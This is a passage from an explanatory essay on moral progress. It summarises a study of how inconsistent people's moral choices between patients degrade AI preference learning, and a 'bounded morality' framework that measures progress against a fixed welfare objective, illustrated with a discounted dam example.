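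Each session contained 60 such choices, and participants completed up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make them harder to recognize. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average. Answers changed more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

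Keswani and colleagues studied people's reasoning by fitting a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree slightly less. Nearly half of the participants fell into groups that relied on fewer features as the study went on. The least consistent participants kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave them.

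These changes affected AI systems trained to learn people's preferences. When the researchers trained a separate system for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. For the least consistent group, errors also tended to increase with time since training. An extrapolative algorithm of the kind in ProgressGym could do even worse. If someone changed an answer out of carelessness, extrapolating in a straight line would turn the slip into a preference three times as strong.

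Keswani and colleagues therefore want AI systems to learn from legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore illegitimate ones, such as those that come from fatigue. But reflection and fatigue can lead to the same choices. A woman who stops considering how much patients drink may have decided after careful thought that it shouldn't matter, or she may be tired and taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of learning from choices, and suggest also asking people for their reasons, as in the interviews behind the moral graph.

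Better evidence would help with part of the problem. Researchers could test whether people were tired, for example by seeing whether the woman considers alcohol again after a night's sleep. In large surveys, much of the carelessness also averages out if it affects answers in both directions. But suppose that, after equally long reflection, one participant decides that a violent past should count against a patient and another decides that it shouldn't. Both changes are legitimate by this standard, which separates changes of mind from noise but doesn't identify which change was for the better.

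### Progress toward a fixed goal

Instead of trying to infer what is better from the record, researchers can state it at the start. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, represent the moral world as a network of beings that affect one another. A function U gives the total welfare of the network at any moment, and the moral value of a course of action is

M = Σₜ γᵗ U(s(t)),

where s(t) is the state of the network at time t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives the future less weight than the present.

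Nobody can work out M exactly, because there are too many beings and consequences. People have to limit their *breadth* (how many beings and relationships they consider separately) and their *depth* (how far ahead they look). Their *moral regret* is the expected loss from these shortcuts compared with perfect reasoning. A society makes progress when it reduces its regret with the resources it already has. It can also expand those resources, for instance through better institutions or technology.

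Suppose a dam brings a gain of 10 in its first year and a loss of 3 in each of the next five, and γ is 0.9. A council that looks only at the first year counts a gain of 10 and builds the dam. If it looks five years further ahead, it finds a total of about −1 and decides against the dam. In this theory, the council's change of mind is progress, even though its goal has stayed the same.

The example also shows how people with identical values can disagree, since one councillor may look further ahead than another. Some disputes in moral history may have been like this. But as with Lewis's witch trials, we can't tell from a record of what people approved of whether they changed their goals or only got better at pursuing them.

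Kanwal and colleagues openly assume a moral standard. They define progress as better performance "relative to a fixed moral objective", and don't argue for any particular values, so their definition works for any U we choose. If we put a minus sign in front of U, the council that looks further ahead will count a gain of about 1 and build the dam, and that will also count as progress under their definition.

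The user of the theory also has to decide which beings belong in the network, so the equations can't settle whether the ban on hen cages was progress.
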